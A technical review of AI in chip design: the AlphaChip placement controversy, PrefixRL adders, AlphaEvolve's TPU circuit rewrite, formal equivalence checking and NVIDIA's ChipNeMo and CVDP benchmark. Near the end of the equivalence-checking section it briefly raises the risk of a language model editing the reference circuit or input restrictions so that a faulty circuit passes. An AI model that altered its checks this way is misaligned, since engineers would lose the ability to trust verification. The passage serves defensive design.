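The 2021 *Nature* paper claimed that AlphaChip's layouts were at least comparable to those of human engineers in all key metrics. The main evidence is a comparison on five TPU modules that were not in the network's pre-training data. Two of the measures concern timing and are based on slack, the time to spare when a signal arrives. Negative slack means the signal is late. Worst negative slack is how late the signal is on the latest path, and total negative slack is the sum of these amounts over all late paths.

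AlphaChip had better worst negative slack than the human engineers on all five modules. Its total negative slack was better on two and worse on three, and its wires were shorter on three. Every layout from AlphaChip and the engineers met the timing and congestion requirements. Three of the five layouts from RePlAce, an academic placement program, were unusable by the same standard. Mirhoseini and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, and reported that it produced 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip on average. For this comparison they gave only proxy measures, not the timing and power figures they reported for the other methods.

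Google published the code in 2022 under the name Circuit Training. In 2024 *Nature* published an addendum with more detail on the method. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum, the new name AlphaChip, and a checkpoint, a file containing the weights of a network pre-trained on TPU modules. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the later Trillium, and seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor for Google's data centres. MediaTek, an outside chip company, has extended the method for its own products.

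These numbers are reasonable evidence that the layouts are usable, because Google's chip engineers could have used their own layouts instead, and Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the engineers' trust. But the numbers can't show whether another program would have done as well with less effort.

### The same designs, placed by other methods

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, studied that question on three public designs. Ariane has 133 macros and about 100,000 cells, BlackParrot has 220 macros and roughly 750,000 cells, and MemPoolGroup has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million cells. The team prepared each design in an open 45 nm library, a commercial 12 nm process and an academic 7 nm library, for a total of nine cases.

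For every case, the researchers obtained macro positions from AlphaChip, RePlAce, simulated annealing, a commercial Cadence placer, and human experts at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and their own university. They then ran each set through the same commercial place and route flow and measured the finished layout. This is a stricter measure than Google used in 2021, when it published figures taken before detailed routing.

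Simulated annealing starts from some arrangement of the macros and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. It keeps every change that lowers the proxy cost. If a change raises the cost, it keeps the change with probability

p = exp(−increase in cost / T)

where T, the temperature, falls steadily during the run. Cheng and colleagues began at T = 0.005. At that temperature the program accepts a change that raises the cost by 0.005 about 37% of the time, which lets it escape from poor arrangements. When T has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, the program accepts the same change about once in 22,000 attempts. They ran 80 copies in parallel and stopped nine times along the way to replace the weaker copies with duplicates of the best eight.

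Annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases. AlphaChip was lowest in two when it started from Google's checkpoint and in one when it trained from scratch. Annealing also gave shorter routed wires than the fine-tuned AlphaChip in seven cases. The paper reports that AlphaChip beat annealing on total negative slack, a measure of timing, in six cases, but its individual figures seem to support five at most. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases, and they took less than 12 hours per design. The commercial placer had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases.

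The results for BlackParrot at 45 nm also show how much computing each method used:

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Total negative slack (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 896 |
| AlphaChip, from Google's checkpoint | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 2.6 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
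| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.3 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | not applicable |

AlphaChip ran for 64 hours, using eight graphics processors (GPUs) and 256 parallel jobs that generated placements. The CPU-hours count each GPU as ten CPUs, as Google did in 2021. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the fine-tuned run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

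The best evidence that Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip competently comes from a version of Ariane that Google published in TSMC's 7 nm process. Google reported a proxy cost of 0.787 on it, where lower is better. Cheng and colleagues did slightly better with AlphaChip, getting 0.761 from Google's checkpoint and 0.772 when training from scratch. Annealing got 0.750, lower than all three AlphaChip results.

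### When a better score means worse timing

In the table, annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst total negative slack, so an engineer who chose a layout by proxy cost would have picked the one with the worst timing. The human experts' layout has the worst proxy cost and the best slack. BlackParrot at 45 nm is an extreme case. On the same processor at 7 nm, annealing beat the fine-tuned AlphaChip in both proxy cost (0.808 against 0.908) and total negative slack (−425 against −1,449 ns).

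To measure the relationship within one method, Cheng and colleagues took 30 good placements of the 7 nm Ariane, all from AlphaChip and all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and ran each through the full flow. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of placements and asks whether the one with the lower proxy cost also has the better final result:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

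At 0, proxy cost is no better than a coin toss at picking the better placement. Thirty placements make 435 pairs.

| Final measure | τ with proxy cost | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 53% |

With a sample this size, unrelated rankings typically give values within about 0.13 of zero, so neither timing result is clear evidence of a relationship.

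Markov (2023) points out in *The False Dawn*, a critique of Google's paper, that the proxy cost includes no timing analysis. Its wirelength term adds up the lengths of thousands of nets, but a few slow paths usually determine a chip's timing. Moving a macro can therefore shorten most of the wires but lengthen one on a path that limits the chip's speed.

Goldie and colleagues had already responded to an earlier version of this experiment, done on Ariane at 45 nm. They said that the correlations were weak but positive, and that machine learning often uses such proxies. They also objected that the experiment left out placements with a high proxy cost, which were most of the placements Cheng and colleagues had reported. This objection has some merit, and it also applies to the new experiment. If all the placements in a sample are good, their scores differ very little, and a score that separates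 good placements from terrible ones may still fail to rank the good ones.

The size of the correlation also seems to depend on the sample. Cheng and colleagues also list the results of nine repeated AlphaChip runs on the same 7 nm Ariane. Proxy cost and total negative slack rank 31 of the 36 pairs of runs in the same order, which gives a τ of 0.72. Ten annealing runs on the design give a τ of 0.29. The 0.09 figure therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the proxy, and a team can't assume that a lower score means better timing without measuring the relationship on its own designs.

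A team that learns this can still use the proxy to discard bad placements, then run the best ten or so through place and route and choose among them by final timing and power. AlphaChip's proxy is at least a fixed formula, whereas an optimiser working against a learned simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors.

### Identical runs that end differently

AlphaChip makes random choices as it trains. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of these choices, so two runs with the same seed should normally be identical. Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's were not. They ran it twice on the Ariane circuit at 12 nm, using the same machine, software and seed. One run converged, meaning that its training error fell and levelled off, but the other run's error never fell. Both trained at about the same speed, so there was no obvious hardware fault.

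They do not determine the cause. One possible cause is that training uses hundreds of parallel jobs, whose results may reach the training program in a different order each time. Whatever the cause, a single failed run is weak evidence that AlphaChip cannot place a given design. For the larger designs, Cheng and colleagues made up to three attempts before recording a failure. Each run on MemPoolGroup takes about 90 hours, so three attempts take more than 11 days.

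Runs that do converge also differ from one another. Mirhoseini and colleagues had looked at this in 2021, when they fine-tuned on Ariane with eight different seeds. The proxy cost had a standard deviation of only 0.0022, and they concluded that the choice of seed hardly mattered. But they reported only the proxy measures. Cheng and colleagues followed their repeated runs on the 7 nm Ariane through to the finished layout:

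| | AlphaChip from scratch, 9 runs | Simulated annealing, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost, mean and standard deviation | 0.949 ± 0.010 | 0.926 ± 0.010 |
| Routed wire (m), mean and standard deviation | 1.008 ± 0.015 | 0.898 ± 0.005 |
| Total negative slack (ns), mean and standard deviation | −160 ± 88 | −94 ± 33 |
| Total negative slack (ns), best and worst run | −60 and −355 | −37 and −141 |

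Across nine runs, AlphaChip's proxy cost varied by about 1%, but its worst total negative slack was nearly six times its best. Three of the runs used the same seed, 333, and their slack ranged from −164 to −355 ns.

This variation weakens some of the comparisons in the main experiment, which used one placement per method in each case. On the 7 nm Ariane, AlphaChip won with a total negative slack of −105 ns to annealing's −141 ns, but −141 ns was the worst of annealing's ten runs, and five of the ten were better than AlphaChip's result. The count of six wins out of nine on timing could easily have been different. Wirelength is a safer basis for comparison because it varies much less and the gap between the two methods is many times the standard deviation.

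A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs a team needs to detect a real difference four times out of five:

runs per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

AlphaChip and annealing differ by 66 ns in average total negative slack, and the typical standard deviation across the two methods is also about 66 ns. A fair test would therefore need about 16 runs of each method. At 36 hours per run, the AlphaChip runs alone would take 24 days on the hardware that Cheng and colleagues used. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many runs.

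Annealing has the advantage of being repeatable. With the same seed and software environment, the version used in these tests produces exactly the same placement on different makes of processor, so an engineer can reproduce a bad result and look for its cause. Outside researchers have also replicated the annealing results.

### Google's objections and the new tests

In November 2024, Goldie and colleagues replied to the first version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, from 2023. They argued that Cheng's team had not run the method as described in *Nature*. The revised study responds to each of their main points and reaches much the same conclusions as the first version.

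| Google's objection | Change in the revised study | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Fine-tuning from Google's checkpoint, plus pre-training on variants of the test designs | No pre-training on a varied set of the team's own modules |
| Too little computing: 26 placement jobs against 512, 8 GPUs against 16 | 256 jobs, still 8 GPUs | Less hardware than Google used in 2021 |
| Training stopped too early | 400 iterations in place of 200, and repeat attempts after a failure | Some runs still failed to converge |
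| Old technologies, 45 nm and 12 nm | Two sets of 7 nm designs | No commercial process below 10 nm with full place and route |

Cheng and colleagues answer the criticism about computing by citing a paper in which Google's own researchers recommend using eight GPUs and indicate that additional placement jobs speed up training without improving the result. This seems a fair answer, and the experiment that Goldie and colleagues cite to show the benefit of more GPUs also stops at eight.

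The value of pre-training is harder to settle. Goldie and colleagues call it the key advantage of the method and compare leaving it out to testing a Go program that has never seen a game. They report that on Ariane, a network trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. Cheng and colleagues, however, found that on Ariane in all three technologies, the network trained from scratch reached a good placement in about the same time as the pre-trained ones.

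However, pre-training did help on a much larger design. They joined four copies of Google's 7 nm Ariane into one with 532 macros, since the 2024 addendum says that Google has used AlphaChip on modules with more than 500. From scratch, AlphaChip failed in every attempt. Starting from Google's checkpoint it succeeded after 189 hours. Annealing took about ten hours on a machine without GPUs and produced a layout with 12% less estimated wirelength. (The public files lack the information needed for full place and route, so there are no timing results for this design.)

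At least one of the new results favours Google. The 2023 study had found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10% shorter when it received the cell positions from an earlier design step, which suggested that a commercial tool was responsible for part of its performance. Cheng and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested the newer code on the 7 nm Ariane.

Goldie and colleagues also objected to comparisons with a commercial placer released years after their method. Cheng and colleagues replied that Cadence's placer was already available in 2019, and that the 2019 and 2020 versions gave similar results on the 7 nm Ariane. The 2021 version gave the shortest wires of the three, and the 2019 version gave the best total negative slack.

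### What Google's private designs leave open

Nobody outside Google can test AlphaChip under the conditions in which Google uses it, so Cheng and colleagues claim too much when they list no remaining gaps in their answers to Google. Google pre-trains the network on modules from earlier TPUs and then places modules for the next one. The new modules probably resemble the old ones, so the distribution shift is smaller than when a network trained on TPU modules places a general-purpose processor such as BlackParrot. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, Google advises users to pre-train on their own modules. A chip company can use its past designs for this, but Cheng and colleagues had to use flipped and shifted copies of a single circuit, and their pre-trained networks did worse than Google's checkpoint.

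AlphaChip may therefore be better than the alternatives on TPU modules and worse on the public designs. Google could largely settle this by publishing a few older TPU modules, or by publishing the results of running the stronger version of annealing on its own modules. The two sides also disagree about how much is already public. Goldie and colleagues describe their code as fully open and complain that Cheng's team would not share some of the circuits from the 2023 study. Cheng and colleagues say that as of November 2025 neither the data nor the code behind the *Nature* paper was fully available, and that everything in their own study is now available.

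Almost everyone in the dispute has an interest in its outcome. Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, which Google claimed to have beaten, and Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. AlphaChip's two lead developers now have their own company in the same field, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. Markov reports that Google dismissed a researcher after he alleged fraud in the work, and that the researcher has sued the company for wrongful termination. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and say that *Nature* investigated and upheld the paper.

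### How a team can check a placement tool

A placement has no correct answer to check against, so a team has to compare the tool with other methods, and the result depends heavily on how much effort goes into those methods. A team that puts much more time into tuning its own model than the baseline will probably find that its model wins. In 2021, simulated annealing looked clearly inferior to AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues then gave annealing two more kinds of move, better starting arrangements and a way for parallel runs to share their progress, and it achieved a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in most cases.

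Google has described its most convincing comparison only briefly. In May 2020 it ran a blind study on 20 TPU modules, comparing layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placers. The engineer responsible for each module ranked the layouts by final quality without knowing which method had made them, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 modules, lost on four and tied on three. Against the other, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. Goldie and colleagues say the vendors' licences forbid publishing such comparisons in detail.

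That study is a good model for an in-house team because it uses the team's own modules, final measures and judges who can't favour their own tool. But it did not include annealing, and the commercial placers have changed since 2020. A team would have to repeat the comparison from time to time, with several runs of any method whose results vary.

Such a comparison protects the chip's quality more than its safety. Moving a macro does not change the circuit's logic, and the signoff checks still cover the finished layout. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the routed layouts obeyed the layout rules except for MemPoolGroup at 7 nm. In that case every method, including the human experts, left some violations because of a flaw in how the macros were modelled. Ordinary timing analysis also detects late signals.

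A layout can pass every check and still make the chip much slower than it could be. The BlackParrot design at 45 nm had a target clock period of 1.3 ns. The slowest path missed that target by 0.230 ns in AlphaChip's layout and by 0.097 ns in the human experts' layout. Without further repairs, the chip could run at about 654 MHz with AlphaChip's layout and about 716 MHz with the experts'. AlphaChip's layout would also use about 2% more power. A team with only AlphaChip's layout could lower the clock speed until the design passed every check, and would have no reason to suspect that a 9% faster chip was possible.

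## Arithmetic circuits found by AI and proved correct

Unlike a chip layout, an adder has one correct output for each input, so engineers can prove that a new adder matches a trusted one, whatever designed it. Two companies say they have used machine learning to design arithmetic circuits for their own chips. In 2021, NVIDIA introduced PrefixRL, a reinforcement learning system that searches for better adders. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite code, including the Verilog for a circuit in a TPU.

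### How a prefix graph adds

Addition on paper runs from right to left, with each column passing a carry to the next. An adder circuit can work the same way, but the last column of a 64-bit adder then has to wait for the other 63. Faster adders compute the carries for several groups of columns at the same time.

The circuit computes two signals for each column. The generate signal is 1 when both input bits are 1, so the column produces a carry by itself. The propagate signal is 1 when exactly one input bit is 1, so the column passes on any carry it receives. In 0111 + 0001, column 0 generates a carry, columns 1 and 2 propagate it, and column 3 receives it, which gives 1000.

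Two neighbouring groups of columns combine into one group with its own generate signal G and propagate signal P:

G = G(upper) OR (P(upper) AND G(lower))

P = P(upper) AND P(lower)

The combined group produces a carry if its upper part produces one, or if its lower part produces one and the upper part passes it on.

A prefix graph is a plan for these combinations. Each node joins two adjacent ranges of columns into a larger one. A four-bit adder needs the carries out of the ranges 1–0, 2–0 and 3–0. The simplest graph builds each of these from the one before, in a chain of three nodes. Adding a node for the range 3–2 lets the circuit compute 3–0 from 3–2 and 1–0. The extra node takes up more area but shortens the longest chain to two nodes. A 64-bit graph has 1,953 optional nodes, so no program could try every possible set of them.

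### Moves that cannot break the sum

PrefixRL changes a graph by adding or removing one optional node at a time. The nodes for the final carries always stay in place. If a move leaves a node without a range it needs, a fixed program makes the graph legal again. For example, adding 3–1 to the simplest four-bit graph creates a node that has to join column 3 to the range 2–1. That range does not exist yet, so the program adds it.

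Every legal graph gives the right sum because it doesn't matter where a range is cut. The circuit gets the same carry signals for columns 3–0 whether it combines 3 with 2–0 or 3–2 with 1–0. The signals for single columns are correct by definition. Each larger node combines correct signals from two adjacent ranges, so its own signals are also correct, up to and including the final carries. A badly trained network can therefore produce a large or slow adder, but the adder will still give correct sums.

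This argument covers only the graph, not mistakes in the program that turns the graph into logic gates or in the synthesis tool that then resizes and duplicates those gates. Finding those mistakes requires checking the finished netlist.

After each move, a synthesis tool builds the circuit and measures its area and delay, and the improvement becomes the reward. This avoids the weak proxy that AlphaChip relied on. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the number of nodes and steps in a graph does not translate directly into the area and delay of the final circuit. However, synthesis is slow, taking about 35 seconds for a 64-bit adder. Training at that width took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 CPUs supporting each GPU, or roughly eight million CPU-hours if the CPUs were busy throughout.

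### Smaller adders, and NVIDIA's use of them

*PrefixRL* (2022) reports adders with up to 16.0% less area at 32 bits, and up to 30.2% less at 64 bits, than existing designs with the same delay. They were worse than a commercial tool's adders only at the lowest delay target. NVIDIA later reported that its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than the commercial tool's at the same delay.

These measurements assume that all input bits arrive at the same moment, though in a real chip they often don't. The system optimised area and delay but not power, because NVIDIA found that power followed area closely in these circuits. The search also did not find the best possible adders. *Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs* describes a later system, ArithTreeRL, that cut delay by up to 26% and size by up to 30% compared with PrefixRL.

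NVIDIA says its Hopper generation of graphics processors contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI, but doesn't say how many different designs there are. The area saved is probably small. One of the 64-bit adders occupies 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 copies were adders of that size, each 25% smaller than the alternative, they would save about 0.14 square millimetres in total on a chip of several hundred square millimetres. The number of copies is better evidence that NVIDIA's engineers trusted the circuits enough to manufacture them than that the circuits saved much area.

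### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve has no equivalent of the legal prefix graph, so its language models can write anything, including a circuit that gives wrong answers, and correctness depends entirely on checking what they write. An engineer supplies working code and an evaluator, a program that scores each new version. The models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database from which the next round starts.

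Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog for a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power. The system found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), such a proposal must pass "robust verification methods" that confirm the circuit still works correctly. TPU designers also validated this one, and Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU. The verification methods probably included a formal proof, but the announcement doesn't name them. In another AlphaEvolve project, on GPU code, Google tested each proposal on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

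The practical gain from the 2025 rewrite was modest, since synthesis tools later in the flow found the same saving independently. Google has since made larger claims. Google Cloud credits AlphaEvolve with discovering more efficient arithmetic circuits for the next TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a regular tool in TPU design and quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into silicon. That description doesn't seem to fit the removal of a few spare bits, so Dean may mean a different circuit. The later account does not name the TPU generation or explain how engineers checked the circuit. Formal checks matter more for a counterintuitive design than for most, because a reviewer can't easily see why it works.

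### Asking whether two circuits can ever differ

Formal equivalence checking compares a new circuit with a trusted reference circuit. The checker first pairs up their inputs and outputs. *EquivFusion* (2026) presents an open framework for these checks. The framework requires the two circuits to have the same number of ports, with the same names and types, and stops with an error if they don't.

The checker then joins the two circuits into one, called a miter. *Towards Equivalence Checking of Classical Circuits Using Quantum Computing* (2024) describes the construction. Both circuits receive the same inputs. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, compares each pair of outputs. An OR gate combines the results, so the miter outputs 1 if any pair differs. The checker must then find an input that makes the miter output 1, or prove that none exists.

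Take a one-bit adder with inputs a, b and an incoming carry c. The reference computes

sum = (a XOR b) XOR c

carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

Suppose a language model replaces a XOR b in both places with a OR b, which takes less area. The outputs below show the carry, then the sum, so 10 means two.

| a, b, c | Reference | Rewrite | Miter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 00 | 00 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 01 | 01 | 0 |
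| 0, 1, 0 | 01 | 01 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 01 | 01 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The rewrite makes 1 + 1 equal 3. The carry is still right in every row, because a AND b already produces it when a and b are both 1. If the model restores the XOR in the sum and keeps the OR in the carry, the miter outputs 0 in all eight rows, and the simpler carry is a valid improvement.

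A table works for three input bits. A 64-bit adder with an incoming carry has 129, which makes about 7 × 10³⁸ rows. Random tests are no substitute. Suppose an adder fails only when a carry enters at column 0 and travels through all 64 columns. A billion random tests would have about one chance in 37 billion of hitting that case. (A careful engineer would test it on purpose, but a less obvious fault could be just as rare.)

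The checker instead turns the miter into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. It translates each gate into a few short conditions. For a gate z = x AND y, they are:

(not z or x), (not z or y), (z or not x or not y)

One more condition requires the miter's output to be 1. The solver tries a value for one signal, works out what follows for the others, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It records the cause of each contradiction as a new condition, which rules out many inputs at once. In the faulty adder, the sums differ only if a XOR b differs from a OR b, which forces both a and b to be 1. The solver returns this input, and the engineer can simulate the circuit on it. For the repaired adder, every attempt ends in a contradiction, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which means the two circuits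 agree on every input.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the new circuit matches the reference, including any mistakes in the reference. This risk is small for an adder, because an engineer can write the reference as a single line of Verilog, `a + b`, and check it by eye. The risk is much larger for a complicated unit. When a language model writes a circuit from an English specification, there is no reference circuit to compare it with.

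A proof can also leave out inputs that the circuit later receives. Suppose a unit adds two eight-bit numbers that the rest of the chip keeps at or below 100. The sum never exceeds 200, so the ninth output bit is always 0 and a rewrite can fix it at 0. An unrestricted check will reject this rewrite, because 255 + 1 needs the ninth bit. If the engineer tells the checker to consider only inputs up to 100, the proof succeeds. But if a later version of the chip sends the unit 200 and 100, it will output 44 instead of 300. Contradictory restrictions are worse, because they permit no inputs and any two circuits then pass. AlphaEvolve's bit removal may have carried little of this risk, since the synthesis tools found the same saving, which suggests that the code alone was enough to show the bits were redundant.

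An equivalence proof does not cover timing or power either. The two four-bit adders described earlier always give the same sum, but one has a longer chain. *Combining Power and Arithmetic Optimization via Datapath Rewriting* (2024) describes a rewriting program called ROVER and finds that ROVER's version of an open-source circuit uses 11% less power and 17% less area than an earlier design for the same job. In the wider tests, designs that ROVER optimised for area saved less power than those it optimised for power. NVIDIA's observation that power follows area may therefore hold for adders but not for other arithmetic. Engineers still need the usual timing and power analysis at signoff.

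Sometimes the solver does not finish. Checkers handle large circuits by finding internal signals that match in both designs, proving them equal, and working towards the outputs. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) notes that synthesis often obscures these matches. Multipliers are especially difficult. A 64-bit multiplier adds up 4,096 one-bit products, and two designs that add them in a different order may have few internal signals in common. The adders also contain many XOR gates, and *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* treats XOR-dense areas separately by turning them into linear equations. A solver that cannot finish should report "unknown", as the specialised solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) do. The team must then reject the circuit or break the problem into smaller cases. If a project running late counts "unknown" as a pass, the check is no longer complete.

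The checker may also have bugs. If a solver finds an input on which the two circuits differ, anyone can confirm the difference by simulating both circuits on that input. A claim that no difference exists is harder to confirm, so some solvers write a log of every reasoning step, which a much smaller program can verify independently. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* describes solvers that produce such logs, and states that their result establishes equivalence "for the gate encoding", meaning the formula. If the checker translated the Verilog into the wrong formula, the log will still be valid, but the conclusion may be false. A second checker that translates the Verilog independently might catch this error, but a second solver run on the same formula would not.

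### Why an unreliable generator can be acceptable

Suppose two teams use a generator that proposes circuits, some of them faulty, and each team keeps every circuit that passes its check. The first team uses simulation tests that miss 1% of faulty circuits. The second uses a complete check, with a correct reference and the right input restrictions.

| Share of proposals that are correct | Faulty share of accepted circuits, tests | Faulty share of accepted circuits, complete check | Proposals needed per correct circuit |
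|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0% | 10 |
| 1% | 49.7% | 0% | 100 |

If circuits are accepted because they pass tests, a worse generator leads to a larger share of faulty circuits among those accepted. When only one proposal in a hundred is correct, half of the circuits that pass are faulty. A complete check rejects every faulty circuit, so a worse generator only increases the time needed to find a correct one. If proposing and checking a circuit takes a minute, the worst generator in the table needs about 100 minutes for each correct circuit.

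The tests would probably do worse than the table suggests, because an optimiser's mistakes are not random. Removing logic makes a circuit smaller, so a search for small circuits that pass the tests favours those without the logic that the tests never exercise. A complete check prevents this because it covers every input.

A complete check also keeps distribution shift from compromising correctness. An unfamiliar circuit may lead the generator to propose more faulty designs, but the solver still rejects them. The team therefore doesn't need to know whether the next chip resembles the training data, as it would with a routability model. It does have to prevent the generator from changing the reference or the input restrictions, because a language model that can edit those files could make a faulty adder pass.

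## NVIDIA's in-house language models and the testing of generated circuit code

An engineer who asks a language model for new circuit code, a tool script or an answer about an old design usually has no reference to prove the result against, so somebody has to test it, and the tests can be wrong too. NVIDIA has published work on both problems. In 2023 it described ChipNeMo, a family of language models trained on the company's own files, and in 2025 it released a set of hardware coding problems on which the best model succeeded about a third of the time.

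### Training on the company's own files

In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) give the best documented account of an in-house language model for chip engineers. They started from LLaMA 2, Meta's open model, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. From NVIDIA's internal systems they collected 23.1 billion tokens (word fragments) of design code, testbenches, documentation and bug reports, then continued LLaMA 2's next-token training on this text. They sampled documentation more often than the rest, which raised its share from 18% of the collected data to 34% of the training text. For the largest model, this training took 20,500 GPU-hours, about 1.2% of the computing Meta had used to train it from scratch. One motive was confidentiality, since a company that runs its own model doesn't have to send its designs to an outside supplier.

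A model trained only in this way continues text but doesn't follow instructions well. The team therefore trained it further on tens of thousands of general conversations and, in some versions, on 1,430 questions and answers written by NVIDIA's own experts. With one training method, the model began to repeat irrelevant answers from the expert-written set when the team trained on it more than once.

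Retrieval gives the model facts it may not have learned. A search program compares the engineer's question with 67,000 short passages from about 1,800 design documents, then adds the eight closest passages to the prompt.

### Answers, scripts and bug reports

NVIDIA tested ChipNeMo on three tasks, one of which was serving as an engineering assistant. For that task, designers wrote 88 questions about specifications, testbenches and the company's build system, and human evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 7. Without retrieval, the best version of ChipNeMo averaged 5.12 and OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 2.84. With retrieval, ChipNeMo averaged 5.68 and GPT-4 averaged 4.52.

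The score of 6.0 given for ChipNeMo in the paper's introduction is its average on questions for which the search found the right passage. When the search missed, the average was 4.78. The figures imply that the search succeeded on roughly 70% of the questions. The search might do worse in daily use, because the designers took the specification questions directly from passages in the documents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that engineers' real questions often have no single matching passage.

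The second job was writing scripts for two chip design tools. One is NVIDIA's own and uses Python. The other uses a scripting language called Tcl, and public material about it is limited. For easy and medium tasks, the table gives the share solved correctly in at least one of five attempts. For hard tasks, which engineers chose from real work, it gives a human score from 0 to 10 for a single attempt.

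| Model | Python, easy | Python, medium | Python, hard | Tcl, easy | Tcl, medium | Tcl, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | 20% | 52% | 1.1 |
| ChipNeMo | 49% | 32% | 3.6 | 45% | 56% | 2.9 |
| ChipNeMo with retrieval | 77% | 36% | 2.3 | 84% | 85% | 0.8 |

GPT-4 solved none of the automatically scored Python tasks, presumably because it had never seen the tool's commands. Using retrieval to supply descriptions of the relevant commands raised scores greatly on easy tasks but lowered them on hard ones. Some of the differences are tiny. The rise from 32% to 36% on medium Python tasks, for example, is one extra task out of 28.

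ChipNeMo did worst, relative to GPT-4, at summarising bug reports. On 30 long reports, evaluators gave its technical summaries 5.05 out of 7, against 6.30 for GPT-4. The models also recommended who should deal with each bug. The version of ChipNeMo in the table scored 4.27 on this, below the 5.00 of a LLaMA 2 chat model not trained on NVIDIA's files. A version trained without the 1,430 in-house examples scored 5.45, so those examples may have lowered the score.

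These results are now dated. ChipNeMo could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so it had to summarise a long bug report in pieces, and both LLaMA 2 and GPT-4 have had several generations of successors. *ChipAlign* (2024) lists later models that other groups adapted to EDA scripts and tool questions. In 2023, NVIDIA's researchers published VerilogEval, a set of problems for measuring whether generated circuit code works. They later published VerilogCoder, a system that writes Verilog and repairs it with a simulator, and CraftRTL, a method for producing artificial training code. By 2025, VerilogEval needed a harder successor.

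### From a prompt to a pass rate

Suppose the prompt asks for a counter that goes from 0 to 9 and starts again. The model returns a Verilog file, and the attempt fails if the compiler finds a syntax error. Otherwise, a testbench feeds clock ticks and resets to the simulated circuit and compares its output with the expected count. The attempt passes if every output matches.

Language models make random choices as they write, so one attempt may pass and the next fail. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If n attempts at a problem include c that pass, the usual estimate is

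pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. With five attempts and two passes, pass@1 is 2/5, or 40%. There are ten ways to choose two attempts from the five, and three of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 70%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

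ChipNeMo's 49% on easy Python tasks is a pass@5 score, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts is correct. A high pass@5 is useful only to a team that can tell which attempt is right. The success rate for a single attempt would be only about 13% if all the tasks were equally hard, but close to 49% if ChipNeMo always solved about half of them and never solved the rest.

### A benchmark that models mostly failed

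By 2025 the standard tests had become too easy. *Revolution or Hype?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known, VerilogEval, as saturating because many models score highly. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NVIDIA's replacement, usually called CVDP, which has 783 problems in 13 categories. About 35 hardware engineers wrote the problems from scratch. The scoring program hides its tests and the reference solution from the model.

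Of the 783 problems, 617 consist of a single prompt and 166 are for systems that can run tools. The scores below are pass@1 at launch on the single-prompt problems that ask for code.

| Task | Problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 36 | 53% | 45% | 32% |
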